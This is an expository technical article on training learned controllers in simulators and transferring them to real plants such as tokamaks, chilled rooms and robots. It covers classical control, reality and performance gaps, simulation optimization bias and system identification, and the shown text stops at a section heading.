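# Simulator fidelity and sim-to-real transfer for learned controllers of physical systems

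## How controllers are trained in simulators and moved to real machines

A controller reads a machine's measurements and sets what its motors, valves or magnets do next. Engineers have traditionally worked out the controller's rule from equations, but over the past decade or so many groups have used a computer to find it by trial and error. Trial and error on a real machine is slow, costly and sometimes destructive, so the trials mostly take place in a simulator, a program that predicts how the machine would respond. The learned rule is called a policy. Control engineers call the real equipment the plant, whether it is a tokamak (a ring-shaped magnetic vessel for fusion experiments), a building's chillers or a walking robot. Moving a policy from the simulator to the plant is called sim-to-real transfer. No simulator matches its plant exactly, and most of the work in this field goes into finding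 out how much the mismatch matters, preferably before it causes damage.

### Feedback and the classical controllers

Suppose a server room has to stay at 22 °C. A thermometer measures the air temperature, a small processor compares the reading with 22, and a valve adjusts the flow of chilled water into a cooling coil. The thermometer then measures the resulting change in air temperature, and the cycle repeats. Åström and Murray (2008), in the widely used textbook *Feedback Systems*, call this loop of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control. If a timer controlled the valve instead, the system would not correct for a hot afternoon or an extra rack of servers.

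Feedback lets an engineer control a system while knowing rather little about it. In one of the textbook's examples, a cruise controller with fixed settings takes a car from 25 to 30 metres per second within about five seconds, for car masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg.

However, feedback can make control worse. If the coil needs several minutes to cool the air, a controller that keeps opening the valve until the thermometer reads 22 will by then have sent far too much cold water. The room gets too cold, the valve closes too late, and the temperature swings back and forth. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat therefore switches off before the error changes sign. Feedback also carries sensor noise into the commands.

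Three classical designs serve again and again as the baseline controller, the one that a learned policy replaces, supplements or has to beat. The commonest is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e_t$ for the temperature reading minus 22, it sets the valve to

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{k \le t} e_k + K_d (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The first term responds to the present error. Used alone, it would leave the room slightly warm permanently, because it provides no cooling at zero error while the computers keep producing heat. The second term adds up past errors and adjusts the cooling until the offset is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, so it partly anticipates future errors. PID contains no explicit model of the room, but someone still has to choose the three gains.

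The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a model in which the plant's next state is a linear function of its present state and the command, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$. It minimizes a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation and the square of the effort. Under these assumptions, the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix of gains, $u_t = -K x_t$, and a computer can calculate $K$ in advance.

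Model-predictive control keeps using the model during operation. At every step, the controller predicts the results of possible command sequences over, say, the next hour and picks the best one that respects the valve's limits. It applies only the first command, then measures again and repeats the calculation. This method works well with hard limits and with forecasts such as tomorrow's weather, but it needs a model accurate enough to plan with and fast enough to run on site.

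### Reinforcement learning

Most learned controllers in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The policy, usually a neural network, issues a command and receives a score called the reward. Over many trials, an algorithm adjusts the network to make high rewards more likely. Designers must write a reward that captures what the operator wants, but they don't need to supply the right command for each situation. For example, the reward might combine a penalty for each degree away from 22 °C with a penalty for electricity use.

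The control problem is usually formalized as a partially observed Markov decision process. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose definitions also suit other physical systems, defines this process with seven components, $(S, A, T, R, Z, O, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states. For the chilled room, a state includes the temperature of the air, the walls and the water in the pipes, and the heat coming off the computers. $A$ is the set of actions, here the valve positions. The dynamics $T$ describe how a state and an action lead to the next state, and $R$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. The policy receives an observation from the set $Z$, such as two thermometer readings, rather than the state itself. The sensor model $O$ describes how states produce observations.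 If the sensors delivered the whole state without noise, the problem would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process.

Since one reading says little about the temperature of the walls, a good policy has to use the history of readings and commands. The formalism condenses that history into a belief, a probability distribution over states. In practice, the survey notes, most work replaces the belief with a compact list of features taken from the raw measurements. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$. With $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many runs,

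$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. If the policy acts once a minute and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward one hour away has $0.99^{60}$, or about 55 per cent, of the weight of an immediate one. If $\gamma$ is too small, pre-cooling a room with thick walls before a hot afternoon would look worthless.

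### Why the trials happen in a simulator

Early in training, a policy's commands are close to random, so they bend things on a robot arm and overheat servers in a computer room. Real trials are also slow. A thousand one-day trials in a real computer room would take almost three years. Aljalbout and colleagues list the cost of hardware, the dependence on human attendants and the difficulty of automating experiments as the bottlenecks in collecting data on real robots. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. Simulated experiments are also repeatable, which is never quite possible on a real machine.

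Engineers were designing controllers on models and then relying on them in real machines long before reinforcement learning. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, notes for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, argues that all of optimal control rests on sim-to-real transfer. Textbooks derive the solution to his first example, LQR, but one can also find it by simulating the system under the current controller, computing how sensitive the total cost is to each command, and adjusting the commands to reduce that cost. Arthur Bryson published a method of this kind for general optimal control problems in 1962. It simulates the system forward, runs the dynamics backward in time to collect the sensitivities, improves the commands, and repeats. The same algorithm, now called backpropagation, trains neural networks. For control, it requires a differentiable simulator; without one, reinforcement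 learning offers another way to improve the policy. On Recht's account, the main change is that people now leave the equations of motion to the simulator instead of writing them out. Lecture slides from Stanford University's Autonomous Systems Laboratory (Stanford ASL, 2026) likewise group model-predictive control, adaptive optimal control and reinforcement learning under optimal and learning control.

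Since the 1960s, researchers in dual control have minimised the expected cost over a range of possible plant parameters to allow for errors in their models. Recht sees this as the ancestor of training on randomly varied simulators. Researchers in robust control, which took shape from the late 1970s, instead sought guarantees that hold over a whole set of possible plants, and they have complained about overconfidence in simulators ever since.

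A classical designer with a linear model can calculate how wrong the model may be before the feedback loop becomes unstable. For their cruise controller, Åström and Murray calculate that even at the most sensitive frequency, the car's response can differ from the model's by up to 87 per cent without loss of stability, provided the unmodelled part is itself stable. There is usually no such figure for a neural network trained in a large simulator of colliding rigid bodies.

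### The reality gap and the performance gap

Two different quantities go by the name "sim-to-real gap" in casual use, and confusing them leads to bad decisions. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real system in dynamics, sensing and actuation. Aljalbout and colleagues define its two main components, the dynamics gap and the perception gap, as averages over situations that occur on the plant. In a compact notation:

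$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{plant}}\big[D(T_{\text{sim}}(s,a),\; T_{\text{real}}(s,a))\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{plant}}\big[D(O_{\text{sim}}(s),\; O_{\text{real}}(s))\big]$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the probability distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $O(s)$ is the distribution of the sensor readings in state $s$. $D$ is any measure of how dissimilar two probability distributions are. The first line measures how much the simulator's next-state distribution differs from the real one, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the plant. The second does the same for sensor readings. Neither formula contains the reward, so a simulator can score badly because of errors that are irrelevant to the task.

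The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. Write $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for its expected return on the plant. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

The survey then states the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising this gap. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a policy that leaves the valve shut would overheat the computers in both simulation and reality, and its performance gap would be close to zero. An operator wants a high return on the plant, and a small performance gap is valuable because it makes the simulated score believable. The gap is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a policy did better in simulation or on the plant, though doing worse on the plant is a much bigger worry.

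Neither gap determines the other. Åström and Murray have a pair of examples that show this with very little mathematics. Let the simulator be

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 100u,$$

where $u$ is the command and $y$ the measured output. With a constant command $u = 1$ the output climbs to 100 and stays there. Let the real plant be $dy/dt = +y + 100u$. Under the same constant command its output grows without limit, so as a prediction of the plant the simulator is hopeless. Now close the loop with the simplest possible controller, $u = r - y$, where $r$ is the desired output. The simulator becomes $dy/dt = -101y + 100r$ and the plant becomes $dy/dt = -99y + 100r$. One settles at 0.99 of the target and the other at 1.01, both almost at once. The reality gap is enormous and the performance gap is negligible.

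In the second example, the plant obeys the simulator's equation, except that each command first passes through two small lags of 0.025 time units, like those a valve or motor drive adds. Under a constant command, the two responses nearly coincide. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked version from a group that writes control-design software, adds measurement noise and notes that the data would hardly show which model was right. An engineer who validated the simulator by comparing recorded responses would therefore have accepted it, yet with the controller $u = r - y$ the simulated loop is stable while the real one oscillates with growing amplitude.

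The Vinnicombe metric, or ν-gap, does predict whether two models will behave alike in a feedback loop. It measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.02 for the pair that look different but behave alike. For the pair that look alike but behave differently, the textbook prints 0.98, but JuliaControl computes 0.888, which is also the result of evaluating the textbook's own formula. Both values are far above one-third, the maximum Vinnicombe recommended.

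The controller matters as much as the models. JuliaControl also tried a gentler controller, $u = 0.2(r - y)$, on the plant with the hidden lags, and the loop was stable with a comfortable margin. It becomes unstable only when the gain is raised from 0.2 to about 0.84. The same simulator error that ruins an aggressive controller therefore barely affects a cautious one. However, the gentle controller settles about 5 per cent short of the target, whereas the aggressive one would have come within 1 per cent had the simulator been right. Reinforcement learning is exposed to this tradeoff because it searches for the highest simulated return, and if the simulator has no lags, nothing in the training discourages the aggressive solution.

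In a companion lecture, *Small World Models* (2026), Recht doubts that the nasty case is widespread. He would not demand sophisticated robust control for most small robotics demonstrations, though he exempts complex aerospace systems. He advises making sure that the model includes the delays and noise between a command and its effect. But extra detail does not always help. In an autonomous driving paper that came up in his seminar, a crude model of the car's geometry of motion, sampled slowly, did as well as a more accurate model that included forces. Recht concludes that a model has to be perfect in exactly the right places, and that one usually cannot know those places beforehand. That is a fair reading of the examples, and it explains why increasing fidelity across the board is an unreliable remedy. It also fits the field experience described in a research workshop's report. *Software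 Engineering for Robotics* (2024) reports that faults still appear on real robots after extensive simulation, that faults found in simulation often fail to appear on the robot, and that field testing remains the gold standard.

### From simulator to approval

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a six-step process for robots. The team first builds a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task. It then reduces the reality gap where it can, mostly by system identification, which means estimating the simulator's parameters from measurements of the plant, and chooses a training method that tolerates the remaining errors. It trains the policy, tests it on the real machine, then corrects the simulator and trains again. A laboratory robot may need only this cycle. Where a failure could injure people or wreck expensive equipment, the team must also set the operating envelope (the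 range of conditions in which the policy may act), install a run-time monitor that can hand over to a fallback controller, and document why the simulator is accurate enough for the claims based on it, all before the first real test. Commissioning then proceeds in stages, often with the policy only recommending commands at first, and in regulated industries an outside authority has to accept the evidence before routine use. Recht doesn't expect this last phase to get shorter. In his experience, it takes years of simulation and pilot programmes before anyone is convinced.

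## Choosing what the simulator must get right

A simulator for control has to represent every variable that matters to the task, and the hard part is deciding which variables matter. A model of the chilled room could simulate the airflow around every server and still produce a poor controller if it left out the minutes-long delay before cold water reaches the coil.

### Sources of error and their symptoms

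Aljalbout and colleagues list the ways simulated robots differ from real ones and give a symptom for most of them. The table summarizes their list, nearly all of which also applies to other physical systems.

| Source of error | Usual simplification in the simulator | Symptom on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted physics | Rigid links, ideal joints, constant battery voltage | Bending and vibration; less torque than the policy needs |
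| Wrong parameters | One fixed value for mass, friction or drag | Overshoot or undershoot |
| Contact | Point contacts and simplified friction | Slipping, unstable grasps |
| Numerical integration | Coarse time steps | Performance degrades over long tasks as small errors add up |
| Actuators | Immediate, proportional response to commands | Late, jerky or unstable motion, mostly at high speed |
| Hidden low-level loops | None, or an idealised version | Commands do not produce the expected motion |
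| Delay and lost messages | Perfect communication | Freezing, slowdown, jerky fallback motions |
| Sensor noise | Independent Gaussian noise of fixed size | Failure when real errors persist over time or depend on the state |
| Wear and heat | A machine that never ages | Slow drift, new vibrations |
| Safety mechanisms | None | Wrong reactions to virtual walls or automatic stops |

Several of these produce similar symptoms, so jerky motion alone does not identify its cause. The low-level loops are especially easy to miss. A vendor's controller usually sits between the policy and the motor, and the vendor often does not disclose its filters and rate limits. The power electronics behind it add hundreds of microseconds of latency and a dead zone around zero, where small commands have no effect. In cooling plants, many chillers have a timer that prevents the compressor from restarting for several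 minutes after a stop. A policy trained without that timer could learn a switching pattern that the real machine will not carry out.

Friction deserves early attention. In their review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate friction, so the policy's commands are too weak to get the robot moving. They also cite a 2019 study in which Collins and colleagues compared several physics engines with a real robot arm. The engines reproduced the arm's own motion accurately but did worse when it pushed objects.

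An error in a simulator's measurements can matter as much as one in its physics. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked their simulator for holding a plasma at the right height, where any uncorrected displacement grows. EXL-50U is a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. They simulated the machine's existing PID controller with its real gains and compared the result with recorded discharges (shots). For shot 17567, the simulated plasma tended to swing widely or escape control, while the real one had oscillated within bounds. The team left the plasma dynamics unchanged, but multiplied the simulated position reading by 2.3 and added noise that persists from one sample to the next. The simulation then produced a bounded oscillation like the recorded one.

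When the target is zero, multiplying the reading by 2.3 has the same effect on the loop as multiplying every PID gain by 2.3, so this was a large correction. The team chose the factor separately for each shot (2.6 for shot 16911), which makes the agreement a fit and therefore weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

### Why more detail does not always help

As Åström and Murray's two pairs of models showed, feedback makes some simulator errors nearly harmless and others much worse. A single equation shows both effects and gives the delay that each gain can tolerate. Let $x$ be the deviation from the target, growing at rate $a$ if nothing corrects it, and let the controller push back with strength $k$ on a measurement that is $d$ seconds old:

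$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d).$$

Without delay this is $dx/dt = (a-k)x$. Every gain $k$ above $a$ is stable, and a larger one always removes the deviation faster. To find where delay ruins the loop, look for an oscillation $e^{i\omega t}$ that neither grows nor dies out. Substituting it gives $i\omega = a - k e^{-i\omega d}$, and separating the real and imaginary parts gives $k\cos\omega d = a$ and $k\sin\omega d = \omega$. Squaring and adding these yields $\omega = \sqrt{k^2 - a^2}$. The loop is therefore stable only if $k > a$ and

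$$d < \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}.$$

If $a = 100$ per second, a gain of 200 tolerates a delay of about 6.0 milliseconds, and a gain of 400 tolerates only about 3.4 milliseconds. Suppose the real delay is 5 milliseconds and the simulator has none. In simulation, the gain of 400 removes deviations three times as fast as the gain of 200, so it scores better and training moves towards it. On the plant, the gain of 400 produces a growing oscillation. Only gains between 100 and roughly 250 work there, and no gain would work if the delay exceeded 10 milliseconds.

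Now suppose the simulator has the right delay but the wrong growth rate, and $a$ is really 150. The gain of 200 still works, and the delay it tolerates falls only from 6.0 to 5.5 milliseconds. This 50 per cent error in the growth rate does no serious harm, whereas omitting the 5-millisecond delay makes the more aggressive controller fail. Refining $a$ while leaving $d$ at zero would make the simulator more accurate but would not prevent that failure.

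Constant offsets are also easy to correct. Xing and colleagues designed an LQR controller on one reconstructed shot and simulated it on another, where it never stayed within 5 millimetres of the target for the required 20 milliseconds. Adding an integral term, as in PID, cut its time-weighted tracking error by about 90 per cent and the learned policy's by nearly 80 per cent. These results all come from simulation, but an integral term removes a constant offset whatever its cause, so the simulator doesn't have to predict the offset.

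How much physics a simulator needs depends on the task. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid conductor that can move but not change shape. They modelled each power supply as a gain plus an offset. Training took 30 to 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card; the team judged full equilibrium solvers too slow for the many trials needed. On the real machine, the policy regulated the plasma's current and radial position for up to 650 milliseconds, while a conventional fast loop handled vertical stability. But it could not fully sustain divertor plasmas, a configuration that depends on the shape of the plasma's edge, which the model leaves out. A general fidelity score would not have shown that the simulator was good enough for the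 first task but not the second.

### How training finds the errors

A policy can score well in simulation because it controls the plant well or because it benefits from a mistake in the simulator, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Koos and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated phenomena. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2020), whose simulated agents learned to exploit the physics engine for an unexpected advantage.

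Part of this effect is purely statistical and appears even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimization bias. Let $\xi$ stand for the uncertain parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when they take the value $\xi$. The quantity of interest is the average over all plausible values, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\pi,\xi)]$. Training has only $n$ sampled simulators, so it maximises

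$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\xi_i).$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average. A trained policy is different, since the search picks it after seeing the samples. Whatever policy $\pi$ one names beforehand, the best score found is at least $\hat J_n(\pi)$. Taking averages over the possible samples, the expected best score is at least $J(\pi)$. This holds for every $\pi$, including the truly best one, and so

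$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The best score found over a sample of simulators exceeds the best true score any policy can achieve by $b_n$ on average. The chosen policy's true score cannot exceed that optimum, so on average it falls short of the policy's score on the sampled simulators by at least $b_n$.

Suppose friction is equally likely to be low or high, and there are two controllers. One scores 60 at low friction and 40 at high, and the other does the reverse, so each averages 50. If training picks the controller with the higher score in one randomly sampled simulator, the winner always scores 60 there, which overstates its true average by 10. With two sampled simulators, the winner averages 60 when both have the same friction and 50 when they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the winner's expected score is 55 and the bias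 falls to 5.

In general the bias never rises as simulators are added. This is because a policy's average over $n+1$ simulators equals the mean of its $n+1$ leave-one-out averages, and the maximum of a mean cannot exceed the mean of the maxima. Muratore, Gienger and Peters base a stopping rule on this. They train further policies on fresh sets of simulators, measure how far each beats the candidate on its own set, and keep enlarging the sets until an upper confidence bound on that advantage is small enough. The method needs a lot of computing, most of it for policies that nobody will deploy.

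They also tried their policies on two real devices, a plate that tilts to centre a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed all but two ball trials and every pole trial, whereas most policies trained on varied simulators transferred. The gap between simulation and hardware was larger for the cart. The team suspected the cause was the cart's badly worn plastic pinion, which the simulator did not model.

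They acknowledge a large gap in the theory. It assumes that the plant comes from the same distribution as the simulators, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine. In the delay example, an engineer could sample a million growth rates between 80 and 120 per second, all with zero delay. The bias would nearly vanish, but the gain of 400 would still fail with a 5-millisecond delay. More samples make the simulated score less dependent on chance, but they can't reveal the effect of a delay that none of them includes.

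### Simulators learned from plant logs

When nobody knows which details matter, one option is to learn the simulator from the plant's own logs. A learned dynamics model is a neural network that takes recent measurements and commands and predicts the next measurements. Training it requires no equations of motion, and the logs already contain the effects of slow valves and hidden filters. To serve as a simulator, the model has to use each prediction as input for the next one.

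Small simulator errors can compound over many steps. If each step adds an error of size $\varepsilon$ and existing errors grow by 1 per cent per step, the total after 400 steps is about 5,250$\varepsilon$, compared with about 98$\varepsilon$ if they shrink by 1 per cent per step. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) treats this long-term divergence as a central obstacle and describes one common remedy, training the dynamics model on several of its own successive predictions instead of one.

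Model errors in states outside the logs are harder to train away. The logs record the plant's behavior only under the old controller. A new policy issues different commands and takes the plant to different states, where the model is extrapolating. If the model's errors there overstate performance, optimization will push the policy toward those states. Forecast tests on held-out logs don't cover them.

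In *From Forecasting to Feedback* (November 2026), Shi, Ding and colleagues from the EXL-50U group measured how far forecasting skill carries over to control. They used a physics solver calibrated to one real shot in place of the tokamak throughout. They collected four datasets from it, all with the same controller and the same added noise. The first kept the physics parameters and the plasma current target fixed, the second varied four physics parameters, the third ramped the current from 495 kiloamperes to endpoints between 200 and 700, and the fourth combined the parameter changes with the ramps.

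The team trained 16 Transformer networks, one for each of four datasets at each of four sizes, from 500 to 5,000 simulated runs. Each network predicted the next millisecond from the previous 30. The team then trained policies inside the four models built from 5,000 runs and ran those policies, unchanged, in the physics solver. They tested three current targets, each under standard and perturbed physics, for six conditions in total. A run counted as complete if it lasted all 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

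More data helped only when it was varied enough. For the narrow dataset, going from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the forecast error on its own kind of data from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised the average error on the other three kinds from 0.960 to 1.060. The average error fell with every increase in size only for the dataset that varied both factors, from 0.528 to 0.381. The control results for the largest models were less consistent.

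| Varied in the data | Average forecast error | Conditions completed | Mean share of run survived | Earliest failure (step) | Completed after training with action noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 150 | 0 of 6 |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 377 | 3 of 6 |
| Current target | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 273 | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 173 | 1 of 6 |

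Three policies completed the same number of conditions, and among them, the better the model's forecasts, the sooner its policy failed. This order doesn't show that good forecasting hurts, because it rests on one failed run per policy, and Shi and colleagues trained only one policy per configuration and ran each condition once. They also gave the physics parameters as an input only to the models whose data varied them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Still, the model with by far the best forecasts produced a policy that lost the plasma less than halfway through one of its runs, and the forecast error did not predict this failure.

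Contrary to common expectations, all five failures in the main comparison occurred with standard physics and none with perturbed physics. Adding random noise to the policy's commands during training, which many engineers do to make policies more robust, cut the completed runs from 19 of 24 to 5. The team tested only one noise setting, so this is weak evidence about noise in general, but it is a good reason to test the effect of added noise before relying on it.

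Shi and colleagues open with a case from the real tokamak, outside their controlled comparison. A learned model had followed a trajectory closely for 1,314 steps, and control inside it had stayed within tolerance. But on shot 10311, the plasma began to drift from its target after the learned controller took over from PID at 1.6 seconds. They do not diagnose the drift, so the cause could also lie outside the learned model, for example in a late measurement or a power supply.

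## Fitting the simulator to the real plant

A simulator built from physical equations still needs numbers that no data sheet supplies, such as how fast a particular room takes in heat or how much friction a worn gearbox has. System identification estimates these numbers from plant data. Because the equations already describe much of the plant's behavior, a few minutes of data can be enough, whereas a simulator learned entirely from logs usually needs far more. But wrong numbers can fit the data as well as the right ones.

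### The procedure

The engineer first chooses a structure, meaning the equations whose coefficients the data will determine. For the chilled room, ignoring the heat from the computers, a simple choice is

$$T(k+1) = T(k) + A\,\big(T_{\text{out}} - T(k)\big) + B\,u(k).$$

$T(k)$ is the room temperature at minute $k$, $T_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature and $u(k)$ the cooling command. $A$ sets how quickly outdoor heat gets in. $B$ is negative and gives the temperature change that one unit of cooling produces in a minute. The structure should cover timing as well as physics. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robotics teams also commonly identify latency, control frequency and actuation delay.

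Next the engineer excites the plant, which means varying the commands enough for each coefficient to have a distinct effect on the measurements. An algorithm then searches for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest total prediction error,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big\| y_k - \hat y_k(\theta) \big\|^2,$$

where $y_k$ is the measurement at step $k$ and $\hat y_k(\theta)$ is the model's prediction of it from earlier measurements and commands. One-step predictions from the room model are linear in $A$ and $B$, so this is ordinary least squares and has an exact solution. With a simulator full of collisions, an optimiser has to run the simulator again and again with different values.

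The fitted simulator must then predict runs that were not used to fit it. Some of these should be closed-loop runs, with the same controller acting on both simulator and plant, because agreement under a constant command is weak evidence of agreement under feedback. After a policy has run on the plant, the team refits the simulator with the new data. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such repeated identification, sometimes done online, as a recent trend.

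### When several answers fit

Suppose the log contains only steady operation, with the room at 22 °C, the outdoor air at 32 °C and the cooling command at 1. The temperature is constant, so $0 = 10A + B$, and the data determine only the ratio $B/A = -10$. The pairs $A = 0.02$, $B = -0.2$ and $A = 0.05$, $B = -0.5$ both fit perfectly. But if the cooling command increases by one unit, the first pair predicts a fall of 0.2 degrees in the first minute and the second a fall of 0.5 degrees.

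This difference can determine whether a controller works. If the command is $u = 1 + K(T - 22)$, a deviation from 22 °C is multiplied by $1 - A + BK$ every minute. With $K = 4.9$, the multiplier is zero for the first pair, so the simulated room returns to target in one minute. For the second pair, the multiplier is −1.5, so the deviation changes sign and grows by half every minute.

Parameters are identifiable if different values would produce different data. The steady temperature is $T_{\text{out}} + (B/A)u$, which depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their ratio, so recording more steady states would not make them identifiable. They can be identified from the response to a step change in the command. If the command goes from 1 to 2 and stays there, both models end up at 12 °C, but after ten minutes the first has cooled by 1.8 degrees and the second by 4.0.

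Even a log full of movement can have this defect. If the existing controller always sets $u = c\,(T_{\text{out}} - T)$, the two terms of the model are proportional and the data determine only $A + cB$. Adding a small test signal to the commands fixes this. The problem also occurs in recent work that reconstructs whole simulated scenes from camera images. Aljalbout and colleagues report that it is particularly hard to infer how objects such as drawers move if nothing moved them during the recording.

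Least squares gives a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Muratore and colleagues point out that one can compute the covariance of the estimated parameters and use it to build a normal distribution for each. If $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the recorded values of $T_{\text{out}} - T$ and $u$, and each temperature change has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. For the steady log this inverse doesn't exist, since one column is ten times the other. With slightly better data the uncertainty is finite but still lies mostly along the line $B = -10A$. Drawing $A$ and $B$ separately would then be a mistake, because it could pair $A = 0.05$ with $B = -0.2$, which puts the steady temperature at 28 °C instead of 22.

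### Fitting a distribution instead of a point

If several parameter values explain the data, it makes sense to keep them all and train the policy across the whole set, as the next section describes. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of parameters $\theta$ after observing real data $x$, as $p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes what was plausible before seeing the data. The term $p(x \mid \theta)$ is hard to compute because a physics engine can produce runs for any $\theta$ but doesn't calculate how probable a given run was.

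*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) avoids calculating the likelihood. It draws many parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and reduces every run to a few statistics, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state and the correlation of these changes with the commands. A model trained on the pairs of parameters and statistics then maps statistics to a mixture of Gaussians over the parameters. Given the statistics of the real runs, the model returns an approximate posterior.

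The first example in the BayesSim paper is a cart balancing a pole of unknown length and mass. From 1,000 training simulations and ten observed runs, BayesSim recovered a posterior with more than one peak, since a long, light pole fits the observed motion about as well as a short, heavy one. A single best fit would have given only one of these combinations. On average, the posterior gave the true mass a higher probability density than simple rejection sampling, an older method, but gave the true length a lower one.

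Ramos and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to move a puck with unknown friction. When the arm usually had only one chance to slide the puck to its target, training on the posterior clearly beat training on the whole prior range. When the arm could keep pushing and correct its mistakes, training on the whole prior range worked very well. So the value of identification depends on how much the policy can correct through feedback. In all these tests, however, the "real" runs came from the same simulator with its true settings hidden, so the correct model was always among the candidates, which can't be guaranteed for a physical plant.

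Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, did fit their simulator to real robots. Their method, SimOpt, starts with a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's parameters and trains a policy on it. The robot runs the policy a few times. The same policy then runs in thousands of simulators with sampled parameters, and SimOpt scores each by its discrepancy from the real observations,

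$$D = w_1 \sum_t \big|W(o_t^{\text{sim}} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big| + w_2 \sum_t \big\|W(o_t^{\text{sim}} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big\|^2.$$

The weights $W$ set how much each observation counts. The distribution shifts towards parameters with low discrepancy, and training resumes. A limit on the size of each shift keeps the new distribution close to the one on which the policy trained.

In one task, an arm had to swing a peg hanging from a soft rope into a slanted hole. The first policy missed. After one update the peg came much closer, and after two it went in on 18 of 20 trials. Each update used only three real runs but took three adjustment steps, each with 9,600 simulated samples. In the other task, opening a drawer, the first policy pushed too hard on the handle and forced its own gripper open. After one update, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The failures that Chebotar and colleagues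 describe went away, but the size of the improvement is unclear because they give success rates only for the final policies.

Letting the policy react in the simulator, instead of replaying the recorded commands, was useful because the team could not measure the rope's exact bend at each moment and so could not reset the simulator to the real state throughout a run. In a simulated drawer test, the team also removed the cabinet's sideways position from the discrepancy. The updates remained meaningful because the arm's reaction to the cabinet still depended on where the cabinet stood.

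The fitted values are not necessarily good measurements of the robot. SimOpt's results showed a correlation between joint compliance and damping, because more damping can offset too much compliance. Errors that offset each other in one kind of motion may not do so in another. The method also adjusted a scaling factor on each joint's commands, which went from 0.5 to values such as 0.25 and 0.44 in the peg task. Such a factor can compensate for errors from many sources, as could the factor of 2.3 that Xing and colleagues applied to the position reading in their tokamak simulator.

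### When the equations are wrong

Fitting parameters cannot add an effect that the equations leave out, but it often hides the omission. Suppose the real room has $A = 0.05$ and $B = -0.5$, and cold water takes five minutes to reach the coil. An engineer raises the command by one unit and finds that the temperature has fallen 2.26 degrees after ten minutes. A model without the delay reproduces this measurement exactly with $A = 0.0253$ and $B = -0.253$, about half the true values. In that model, the controller $u = 1 + K(T-22)$ is stable for any positive gain $K$ up to about 7.8, but in the real room it becomes unstable above about 0.62.

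The fit doesn't completely hide the missing delay. Halfway through the test, the fitted model predicts that the room has cooled by 1.2 degrees, but the real temperature hasn't changed. Plotting the errors against time would reveal the delay, though the average error might look acceptable. In this case, adding the delay to the equations fixes the problem.

Sometimes nobody can write down the missing physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that identification may then be ineffective, for instance if a simulator treats soft bodies as rigid. An alternative is a residual model, a learned correction to the simulator. It can correct the predicted state,

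$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t),$$

or alter the command before the simulator applies it, so that $s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,\, a_t + \delta(s_t, a_t))$. In both cases the correction is part of the simulator. A residual policy, by contrast, changes the commands sent to the plant.

### A learned actuator for ANYmal

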